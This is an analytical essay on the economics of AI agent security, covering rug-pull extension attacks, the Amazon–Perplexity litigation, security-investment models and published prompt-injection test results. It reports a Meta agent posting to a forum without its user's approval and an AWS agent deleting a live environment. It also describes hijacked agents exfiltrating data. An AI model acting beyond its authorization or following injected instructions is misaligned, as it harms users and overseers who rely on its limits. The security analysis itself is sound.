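Unit 42 uses the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a server is harmless when the user connects it and becomes malicious later. An attacker who takes over the project can, for example, add a step that copies the user's data to an outside address. People who keep their software up to date, which is normally good security practice, install the malicious version without noticing. Thoughtworks advises users to pin the version of each OpenClaw extension they install, and Unit 42 advises organizations to repeat their security checks whenever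 a local server changes, though both precautions also delay useful fixes.

Unit 42 considers a remote server safer if a trusted organization maintains it, as GitHub does for its own service. The user then depends on GitHub's security instead of a stranger's. But a remote server can change without the user installing anything, and even a trustworthy one doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the server's tools.

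Authentication solves only part of this. It can confirm that the agent has reached the right server and that the server is dealing with the right account. In a rug pull, both checks may pass because the code has changed behind the correct address. Unit 42 regards OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, as a secure way to delegate permissions, but says it has a blind spot for agents that operate a computer or browser as a person would. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's logged-in browser doesn't need a separate grant of access, and the website may not be able to tell the agent from the user.

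### Security as a reason to keep rivals out

A website that can't recognize agents has a security problem. It may also have a commercial reason to keep them out, and a rule that blocks agents can serve both purposes.

Kapoor and colleagues worry that the companies that already dominate search, shopping and communication will also control the agents people use for these services. These companies could make their services work best with their own agents, which would strengthen network effects and make switching even harder. They could also steer purchases toward their own products or toward sellers who buy advertising.

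The proposed alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare sellers, shield the user from tracking and make it easier to leave a platform. To make this possible, the proposal includes open standards for connecting services, public access to computing power and models, and rules against shutting out competitors.

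OpenClaw is a partial test of this proposal because it also runs on machines that its users control. Local control didn't protect those users from malicious skills on ClawHub, and left them to judge each skill themselves. Even an agent that is loyal to its user can install something harmful. Kapoor and colleagues ask for open safety standards alongside open connections, but the malicious skills on ClawHub suggest that the standards need to be ready first.

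### Amazon and Perplexity

The clearest test of the exclusion problem so far involves Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from a user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

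Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, arguing that Perplexity's Comet browser created security risks and covertly accessed private customer accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

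On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Perplexity appealed. In a brief supporting the company, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), joined by Mozilla and others, explained that only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The user's password also stays on that computer. The groups argued that letting website owners control which tools people use to reach their sites would harm competition.

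Perplexity sees some of what its users see. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return the next instructions. If the page shows past orders or a home address, Perplexity could receive those, even though it never gets the password.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". In September, the court rejected a further request from Amazon.

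The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to access websites. The court left open claims based on contract or other kinds of wrongdoing, and said the answer might differ for an agent whose company contacts the website directly. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, whose law blog published McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the footnote.

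Amazon soon turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on December 1 a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads.

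### Telling security from pretext

A useful test of a platform's rule is whether a rival could comply and still offer its product. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes two of Amazon's conditions for agents. The first requires agents to identify themselves, which easily passes the test because they can do so and still shop. The second limits them to the public parts of the site, where they can't use a customer's account to buy anything. This limit has a security purpose, because agents could do the most damage inside those accounts, but it excludes careful shopping agents along with careless ones.

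Amazon's complaints about Muse are also only partly about security. It says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details, which would be a serious risk. Meta says Muse can't see passwords and keeps them in secure storage. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which may make recommendations worse but isn't a security problem.

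Perplexity has a commercial interest in access, and its own product may not be safe either. In November, users sued the company, alleging that its Comet browser recorded the websites they visited even after they had turned that collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, websites have good reason to be cautious about what Comet collects.

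In comments that follow McCarthy's analysis, Goldman accepts that website operators need legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need. The refusal to identify Comet shows how this can harm security. A website that can recognize an agent could watch it for fraud or require the customer to confirm a large purchase, but it can also block the agent. As long as blocking is likely, developers have a reason to make their agents look human. Amazon could weaken that incentive by publishing security conditions under which identified agents may buy things, and applying them to its own agents too.

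## Whether competition lowers investment in security

A platform that opens early, seldom asks for approval and isolates little may win users from a more careful rival. The case that competition therefore makes firms invest too little in security rests on four premises:

- Security controls cost a product speed or function.
- Buyers cannot judge how good the controls are.
- Part of the loss from an attack falls on people other than the platform.
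- Market share won early tends to last.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies much of this argument to AI in general. It argues that companies may have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It doesn't estimate how large either effect is.

A platform has a commercial reason to adopt a control when

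own losses avoided + sales gained by being secure > cost of the control + sales lost to inconvenience or delay

If the premises hold, the left side is small and the right side is large. Buyers don't reward security they can't judge, and the calculation leaves out losses to strangers. Competition mainly affects the two sales terms, which are on opposite sides, so it could raise or lower security. A platform with no rivals could also ignore strangers' losses. Evidence that agent products are insecure is therefore not enough to show that competition is to blame.

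### Controls cost speed or function

Lockdown Mode is the clearest case among agents of giving up usefulness for security, since OpenAI turned agent mode off entirely in it to keep data from leaking. Software companies faced the same choice long before agents. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a founding paper of security economics, points out that Windows 95 had little or no security support and that programs could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Compulsory controls would have made work harder for outside developers, whose programs were a large part of Windows's appeal to customers.

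Not all security controls make an agent less useful or convenient. Restricting it to cached pages does, as do strict provenance rules on small models. But some ordinary isolation doesn't. For example, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts, so even a firm that cared only about convenience would want it.

### Buyers cannot judge the controls

Anderson illustrates this problem with the used-car market. Suppose half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers would offer about $2,000, so owners of good cars keep them and mostly bad ones are left for sale. A platform that pays for a carefully built sandbox is like the owner of a good car. If customers can't tell its sandbox from a poor one, the platform can't charge more for it or use it to win users.

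Companies advertise security, as several of OpenClaw's rivals did in early 2026, presumably because customers want it. But those customers may be unable to check how secure a product is, so a company can satisfy them with a reassuring claim, which is much cheaper than implementing security controls.

### Part of the loss falls on others

Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks there became careless and fraud spread. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they used the money more effectively. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the premise well. It also suggests that the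 amount a firm spends on security is a poor measure of how secure its product is.

People also tend to spend less on security that protects others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might gladly pay $100 to protect their own machine but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, compares an insecure computer to a coal fire whose owner doesn't compensate the people who breathe its smoke. A hijacked invoice assistant that sends fraudulent bills to a firm's customers would likewise harm people outside the firm.

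Platforms bear some of the loss, because customers who lose money may leave and because platform companies run agents on their own systems. The premise requires only that others bear part of the loss, which is hard to deny. The disagreement is over how large that part is.

### Early market share lasts

Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and can be hard to switch away from. Anderson argues that these features favor a single dominant firm, so a company that wants to dominate must move quickly. He describes the resulting philosophy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets. He also cites a result from network economics that the total value of a company's customers equals what it would cost them all to switch to a competitor. If 100,000 people would each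 need $50 worth of effort to leave an agent platform, its customer base would be worth $5 million.

Browsers are a counterexample, since an early lead didn't protect Internet Explorer and Firefox from a rival with Google's resources. Chrome arrived years after both, yet Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, puts its market share at 53.2 percent in 2017. Google promoted Chrome at launch as fast, simple and secure. Agents may be harder to leave than browsers, but today's platforms are too new for anyone to know.

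### What a firm would spend on its own account

Even a firm that had no rivals and bore every loss itself would leave some risk in place. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much such a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

- *L* is the chance of an attack multiplied by the money the firm would lose if the attack succeeded.
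- *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security.
- *z* is what the firm spends on additional security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The firm chooses *z* to maximize its expected savings minus its spending:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Each additional dollar buys a smaller reduction in risk than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function *S*, the firm should spend at most *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. That is roughly 37 percent of the expected loss, so a firm that expected to lose $100,000 should spend at most about $37,000. Other assumptions about *S* can justify spending more.

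A firm may also be right to spend little on its most vulnerable information. If a system is extremely hard to protect, a moderate budget hardly changes the outcome, and the same money may do more good on a system of medium vulnerability. Some developers might reason this way about prompt injection. If training a model to resist it seems hopeless, it may make sense to spend the money on isolation or to accept the risk.

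Low spending is therefore weak evidence of a market failure. But Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own losses and exclude catastrophic ones. Their model also covers a single period, so it has no first-mover advantage, and it includes no competitors. The model provides a baseline for the four-premise argument but does not test that argument.

### One provider and several rivals

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to a language model to *m* firms competing for the same customers. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model for customer service. It lowers their costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking. These mistakes damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. On the agent market, the provider would be a model developer and the firms would be platforms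 built on its model.

The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, which in this model means collecting data and training on it. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Next, each firm may add safety training of its own. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell.

If the provider's own investment is negligible, each firm chooses a safety level, measured in training examples, of

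(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols mean the following:

- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data grows.
- b is the avoidable cost of accidents per sale at the model's starting level of safety.
- λ is what one more training example costs the firm.
- A is how fast the firm's profit falls as its cost per sale rises.

Competition enters through A:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

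q = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

Here γ measures how substitutable the firms' products are, from near 0 for products that hardly compete to near 1 for almost identical ones. M is the number of customers, and q is roughly how much each customer buys from each firm. The term a is the cost per sale that no amount of safety data could remove, and w is the cost of running the model for one sale. The 1 in the second formula is the most anyone would pay for a unit.

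Tsoy compares this with the level that would maximize the combined profit of the firms and the provider. The formula for that level is the same except that A is smaller, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

### Why five rivals invest both more and less

When γ = 0.8, the products are close substitutes. With β = 1, five competing firms and everything else unchanged, the factor is 4.4/1.2, or about 3.7. The safety level depends on the square root of A when β is 1, and the square root of 3.7 is about 1.9, so each firm invests about 1.9 times what would maximize joint profit.

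Yet each firm also invests about 20 percent less than it would with only one rival. In the table, 100 is the safety level each firm would choose if there were only two.

| | Two rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level each firm chooses | 100 | 80 |
| Level that would maximize joint profit | 77 | 42 |
| Level that would maximize Tsoy's "market welfare" | 107 | 73 |
| Each firm's sales, with two rivals set at 100 | 100 | 54 |

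Firms invest more in safety than is in their joint interest because safety helps them take customers from one another. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Customers who switch from rivals are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole.

The 20 percent drop comes from the smaller size of each firm. Safety training is a fixed cost, which a firm pays once however much it sells. With five rivals, each firm sells a little over half as much as with two, so saving one cent per sale earns it far less. The desire to take customers from rivals offsets only part of this. Since β is 1, a 20 percent lower safety level raises the cost of avoidable accidents by 25 percent per sale.

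Both results address whether competition lowers investment, but they compare different things. According to the first, five rivals would invest less if they formed a cartel, which counts in competition's favor. According to the second, they would invest more if three of them left the market, which counts against it.

With five rivals, making the products more alike (raising γ) lowers the safety level until γ reaches about 0.82, then raises it slightly. At first, tougher competition mostly reduces what each firm earns, but when products are nearly identical, a small cost advantage attracts so many customers that investment becomes more worthwhile again.

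### Why the provider may invest too little

A provider's safety work can benefit every firm that uses its model, so it would often be cheaper for the provider to do the work once than for five firms to each do it themselves. But the provider pays for the work before it bargains over fees, and the firms then keep part of the benefit. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it keeps half of what its work is worth to the firms.

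A provider that keeps half the benefit of collecting data may collect less than half the amount that would maximize joint profit. Tsoy counts *n* of the provider's examples as *n* raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, because they are less relevant to a firm's task than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5 and the firms still do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of that amount. The firms would be better off if they all paid the provider to collect more, but each negotiates separately, so none of them offers to.

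Customers wouldn't notice a difference in this example, because each firm makes up the shortfall with its own training, but all five firms waste effort by doing the same work. The provider's choice affects safety only when it invests so much that the firms add nothing. It can then invest too little or too much by the joint-profit standard, because competition raises what the firms will pay for a safer model. With five rivals, subscriptions and the numbers above, the provider would invest too little if it kept less than about 27 percent of the benefit.

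In Tsoy's extension of the model, having several providers doesn't change the safety level as long as firms find it hard to switch between them. Competition among providers only lowers their fees. Firms that build on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, generally end up with less safety because no provider is investing on their behalf.

### Minimum standards in the model

Tsoy first considers a minimum safety level for the finished product. A minimum below what firms already choose changes nothing. In the example with five rivals, a minimum of 75 would have no effect, while a minimum of 100 would make each firm raise its level by a quarter. The provider never responds by investing less. But the firms' profits fall, and if the minimum is strict enough, they may stop using the language model.

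A regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider. Firms might then do less training themselves, but the combined level wouldn't fall. As long as the firms still do some training, a moderate minimum also increases joint profit, because it makes the provider do work that the firms would together have been willing to pay for. An excessive minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

Fines raise b, the avoidable cost of accidents, and so raise investment at the expense of profit. Subsidies lower the cost of safety data, but somebody has to pay for them. Tsoy notes that in an earlier single-firm model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could backfire and reduce safety, but this doesn't happen in Tsoy's model. The results differ because the models describe safety costs and bargaining differently, so it would be unwise to rely on either without evidence from real markets.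 Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which requires an auditor who can measure safety accurately.

### Testing the model's assumptions

In Tsoy's model, safety spending never makes the product less useful. The firm has already chosen its preferred balance between safety and usefulness, and more data helps it get closer to that balance. This assumption is reasonable for training a chatbot not to give legal advice, but much less reasonable for a sandbox that blocks websites or a rule that stops payments to new accounts.

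The conclusion can change if a control makes the platform less useful. Suppose a control saves a platform 2 cents per sale in accidents but makes each sale worth 3 cents less to the customer. If demand is as Tsoy describes, this is equivalent to raising the platform's costs by 1 cent, and no platform would adopt the control voluntarily. If the control saved 4 cents instead, every platform would want it. The number of rivals affects how much a platform gains or loses, but not whether it gains or loses. That depends on how much of the accident cost the platform bears and how much its users dislike the restriction.

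Tsoy also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents and suffers no damage to its own reputation. In his extension, dividing the existing liability between the provider and the firms makes no difference to safety; the provider simply charges higher fees. Adding new liability has two opposite effects, because it makes accidents more expensive but also reduces sales, and with them the return on safety. The extension assumes that the provider and each firm negotiate over the amount of safety training as well as the fee, but in practice a model developer may struggle to check what a platform has done.

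The assumption fits a developer that only sells access to its model. It fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, since they also sell agents under their own names and would take much of the blame for an accident.

The most important assumption is that market welfare includes the firms' and provider's profits and what consumers gain from the product, but not the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. By this measure, each of the five rivals already invests too much, choosing 80 when the best level is 73, and a minimum of 100 would lower welfare further.

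Tsoy provides a formula that includes the harm to consumers, and in this example a small amount of harm reverses the result. Suppose that all the harm is avoidable. If each dollar that accidents cost the firms comes with more than about 22 cents of uncompensated harm, the five rivals invest too little. If it comes with a full dollar, the best level of investment is almost exactly 100, so the minimum that looked harmful is about right. Harm that no investment can prevent lowers the best level, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more and cause more unavoidable accidents.

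For agents, 22 cents seems a low threshold. If an invoice is forged, the customer could lose the whole payment while the platform loses only some goodwill. The formula would treat losses to outsiders the same way, which would lower the threshold further.

Some of the omissions are harder to correct. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that accidents become rarer in a smooth, predictable way as training data grows. Successful attacks may not decline this way if attackers look for a new weakness after each fix. The firms also invest once and at the same time, so the model doesn't test the strongest reason to expect a rush, which is that a firm can win lasting customers by releasing its product first.

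### The launches after OpenClaw

Companies rushed out similar products soon after OpenClaw's success in early 2026. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were "fast-tracking" agents more acceptable to businesses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy".

OpenClaw and its competitors influenced each other. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January, after OpenClaw's launch, and the attention Cowork received drew more people to OpenClaw. In March, Anthropic added Dispatch, which lets a user start a Cowork task from a phone while the agent runs on their computer. Snowflake, a data company, released a similar agent for office work.

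Several of these companies competed on security. Nvidia presented NemoClaw as a set of services that made OpenClaw more reliable and secure. At its first developer conference, Perplexity pitched its agents as safer than OpenClaw and announced a business version of one of them. It also previewed an agent that runs on a Mac and can read local files, so it was expanding its agents' access while advertising their security.

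Axios quotes an enthusiastic user who said that Cowork with Dispatch could do 90 percent of what OpenClaw did "in a 90% more secure way". Nobody measured either figure, but the comment shows at least some customers see security as a reason to choose a product. It also suggests a popular insecure product can create an opening for a safer one.

These launches are the most direct evidence that rivalry hastened agent releases, but they aren't strong evidence. Axios attributes the announcements to the excitement around OpenClaw, but doesn't report when the companies had planned to release anything. Nvidia and Perplexity also held conferences that month, which explains some of the timing. Even if the companies did hurry, they may not have skipped security work, since a company can also speed up a launch by adding staff or leaving out features. Internal schedules showing that a company shortened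 a security review after a rival's launch would be much better evidence.

The launches don't show that rivalry delayed a release either. A company that feared losing to a safer product might delay its own to test it more, but none of the companies in Axios's account described doing so.

### Incidents at Amazon and Meta

Firms sometimes neglect security even when they run agents on their own systems, so losses falling on other people don't seem to be the only cause. The Financial Times, cited by Axios, reported that somebody at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, gave an AI agent the wrong permissions and that the agent deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

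An in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee using it. The Information, in a report cited by Axios, said another employee followed the advice and gave staff access to sensitive company and customer data as a result. Meta confirmed the unapproved post and said it had no evidence that any employee had looked at the data.

Amazon and Meta suffered much of the harm themselves, although an outage can also hurt Amazon's customers, and some of the exposed data was about Meta's customers. Both companies employ many security specialists and had strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment, so externalities can't fully explain the weak controls. Inexperience is probably another cause. Nick Durkin, the technology chief of the software company Harness, told Axios that most companies were still working out who may act, what an agent may do and how to keep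 track of its decisions.

Myers West's explanation is closer to the competition argument. She attributes the outage to Amazon's push for its staff to use agents, which she sees as continuing the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Her account is compatible with the Financial Times', because people in a hurry make more configuration errors. But there is no direct evidence that pressure from rivals led to this error.

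Two incidents are too few to show how often such failures happen, and even a company that invested the right amount in security would have some. But they give some reason to doubt that making firms bear their own losses would be enough to make them invest adequately. A firm also has to know where losses are likely to come from, and with a technology this new, it may learn that only after a loss has occurred.

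### What browsers and patches show

The best historical evidence on how competition affects security is about patches, the updates that fix known flaws. A vendor that releases patches faster leaves its users exposed for less time, and researchers can measure how long each release takes.

Jo studied 586 flaws in web browsers that vendors discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money mainly from the search traffic that users generate. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but for a given number of competitors, a more dominant vendor patched more slowly. Security seems to have been best when there were a few strong rivals and none was too far ahead. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) is a later journal version of this work.

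Jo also provides a simple model of why this might happen. Each of *n* browser makers chooses a level of security, and users who are willing to switch divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to it. If *B* is the share of users who never switch, each maker's security level is proportional to

√[(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)/*n*²]

With one browser maker, the level of security is zero, because everyone needs a browser and has no alternative. Security is highest with two makers and falls as more enter. With five makers it is 20 percent lower than with two, the same drop as in the example from Tsoy's model. The match is a coincidence, but in both models a firm gains less from a fixed investment when it serves a smaller part of the market.

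The formula also implies that each maker invests about 29 percent less in security if half of all users never switch than if everyone were willing to. Lasting market share can therefore weaken security, first by encouraging firms to rush and later by giving them less reason to improve.

By contrast, the earlier *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws common to several vendors' products and found that competition affected how quickly the vendors released patches. Jo counts it among the studies in which more competition led to higher quality.

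The two studies define competition differently. Jo looked at how concentrated a single market was over ten years, while Arora and colleagues looked at how many vendors shared a flaw, across many kinds of software and, according to Jo, over four years. Arora and colleagues also found an effect from vendors that shared the flaw but sold in a different market. Those vendors weren't competing for the same customers, so something other than rivalry must have caused the effect. The reason may be that a patch from any vendor alerts attackers to the flaw, which makes it urgent for the others to fix it.

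Neither result transfers easily to agents. Jo's result covers one kind of product, and browser makers may have sped up their patching over those years for reasons unrelated to competition. Patch times also measure how quickly a company responds to a flaw, not how careful it was before release. A closer precedent for agents would be browser makers' decision to sandbox web pages, but patch times can't show whether competition led to that decision.

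The ability to patch may encourage companies to release products too early. *Sell First Fix Later* models a vendor that can fix every copy of a program for little more than the cost of writing the patch, which gives it a reason to release a buggier product sooner and repair it once it has more customers. In this model, a monopolist releases its product with fewer bugs but later than would be best for society. Some of the haste that people blame on competition could therefore benefit users by giving them a useful product sooner. This argument is weaker for agents, because a patch can't recover stolen files or reverse a payment.

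Large firms may also be better able to pay for security. Myers West describes a long-standing belief in the industry that giants like Google and Apple would look after security because they could afford scarce specialists. She objects that they spent money mainly where it helped to sell their products. After the Heartbleed flaw exposed web traffic worldwide, technology companies paid for maintenance of OpenSSL, the free encryption software that contained the flaw. In her view, the money came at moments of crisis and was never enough.

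Her objection fits the models better than it may seem. A large firm can spread the cost of security over more sales, but it still needs a reason to spend. In Jo's model, that reason comes entirely from users who notice better security and switch to it. Browser users, or at least the experts who advise them, can compare vendors because patch dates are public, but few people could compare two agents' sandboxes.

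## Whether customers can see and reward security

The used-car example that Anderson applied to software comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars). Akerlof showed that such a market can keep shrinking, because once owners of good cars withdraw, the average car is worse and buyers offer even less.

Suppose two invoice assistants do the same work equally well. One keeps the bank login out of the agent's reach and can contact only three servers. The other stores the login next to the agent and has an open network. Both sellers advertise "enterprise-grade security". With invented figures, per customer and month:

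| | Isolated agent | Exposed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $30 | $30 |
| Expected loss from attacks | $2 | $12 |
| Worth to a customer who knows this | $28 | $18 |
| Cost to supply | $24 | $15 |

The isolation costs $9 and saves $10, so informed customers would pay for it. Customers who think they are equally likely to get an isolated or an exposed agent will offer at most $23, which doesn't cover the careful seller's cost of $24. Once they realize that only exposed agents are left, they offer $18. Unlike the owner of a good car, a software company can stop paying for the isolation and stay in the market.

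The comparison with cars is imperfect. A car's owner usually knows its faults, but a platform that has never had anyone attack its agent may know little more about the agent's faults than its customers do. Customers don't learn much from using the agent either, because a hijacked agent can send files to a stranger and still return a normal-looking answer.

Customer demand can improve security only if customers

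- care about it enough to give something up,
- can compare products,
- can switch to a better one, and
- bear enough of the loss to make the effort worthwhile.

Businesses that deploy agents probably meet the last condition better than most. Durkin of Harness told Axios that companies will be responsible for what their agents do. It is much harder for these businesses to compare the security of different platforms.

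### What developers disclose

At the end of 2025, customers could find little publicly available safety information to compare for most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Publishes no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Has no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documents a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
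| Documents no guardrails at all | 9 |
| Lists at least one compliance standard | 25 |

A system card is a developer's formal report on a system's behavior, testing and remaining risks. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers pointed to the safety report for the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer objects that an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and policies. Our two invoice assistants could run on the same model and cite the same card.

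Most of the nine agents with documented sandboxes were coding tools or browser agents. Of the 13 products for building business agents, seven had documented guardrails that customers could set up but no documented containment. These enterprise products also had the most gaps overall, with no public information for 66 percent of the safety questions, compared with 44 percent for chat products. This is surprising if businesses are the more demanding customers. Some vendors may share test results privately, which would help large customers with purchasing departments but not small firms.

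The AI Agent Index did not test any of the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 percent responded, according to the index's *Further Details*. A company that never described its excellent sandbox would look the same as a company with no sandbox. The index is therefore good evidence of what customers can see, but weak evidence of how secure the agents are.

Nine of the 30 products reported results on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results. Staufer calls this asymmetry "a weaker form of safety washing". The reason may be more innocent, since developers had standard tests for capability but no agreed test for an agent's security.

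### Four reports that don't compare

Disclosure has improved since then, though unevenly. VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published on prompt injection by the spring of 2026.

| Developer | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, with attackers who adapted to the model | In the browser, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them |
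| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Known attacks through connectors | A robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better |
| Google (Gemini 3) | No published injection test | A claim of greater resistance, without a figure |
| Meta | Its guardrail software, on the AgentDojo benchmark | Successful attacks fell from 17.6 to 1.75 percent |

Anthropic published by far the most and has the worst-looking number. Its 31.5 percent and OpenAI's 0.963 measure different things, but a hurried buyer could easily conclude that OpenAI's model is safer. A developer that expects buyers to make this mistake has a reason to publish less.

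Buyers could reverse that incentive by assuming the worst about any developer that doesn't publish its results. Developers with average results would then gain by publishing them, and soon only those with the worst results would have a reason not to. VentureBeat similarly recommends treating an agent as untested if its vendor has no figure for the way the buyer will use it. But the strategy only works if buyers can reject vendors that don't publish, and if a common measure shows buyers when a result is average.

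The improvement also leaves out most of the market. These four companies develop models, while many of the gaps in the index were at companies that build agents on other companies' models. A customer can't learn from a longer Anthropic report how one of those companies stores their bank login.

### The test Anthropic paid for

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic marketed its product as more secure than a named rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. It cited the Trajectory Labs test, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode.

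In each of the 72 scenarios, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so none of the models in the comparison had faced them before. Both products used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, instead of the vendors' own browser extensions and their safeguards.

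The design has strengths, but nobody adapted the attacks to the models under test, as a determined attacker would. The use of Opus 4.7 may favor OpenAI, because a new Claude model might share weaknesses with an old one, although Anthropic may have fixed some of those weaknesses since.

The results without the reviewers change how the comparison should be read.

| | Reviewer off | Reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
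| Newest Claude models | 0.09 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03 percent | 5.83 percent |

If each of the three Claude models faced 720 attacks, a 0.09 percent success rate means about two of the 2,160 attacks succeeded, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect, a second run with the same underlying rate would produce zero successes about one time in seven. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42.

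The test supports the claim that the newest Claude models resisted these attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It provides almost no evidence on whether auto mode adds protection against injection, although Anthropic presented it under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk". Anthropic says further down that the results measure the underlying model and not all the safeguards a product might have.

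Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective sample size would be 72, and the rate could be as high as 4 percent.

None of this covers other kinds of attack. Willison (2026) doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like a routine step in running a project's tests. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's later attacks on Opus 5 each succeeded in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate, but they show that it isn't zero.

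Anthropic also paid for the test and doesn't say whether it had promised to publish the result either way. If every vendor commissions tests and releases only the flattering ones, customers will see several winners. Anthropic does disclose that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the outcome. The comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it is already dated.

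Still, the test shows that at least one developer expects security to win customers, at least when the control also removes interruptions.

### Different defaults for businesses

Businesses get more say over an agent's controls than individuals do. When auto mode reached Claude Code's Team plan in March 2026, an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August, auto mode became the default on Team and individual plans, but Enterprise customers kept their old default so that administrators had time to review the change.

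Anthropic expected to make auto mode the starting mode for Enterprise customers within about a month. On October 22, more than ten weeks after the announcement, it was still promising to email their administrators before the switch. By November 12, the user handbook described auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, which suggests that the switch came soon after October 22, but Anthropic's own announcement still listed it as optional for Enterprise.

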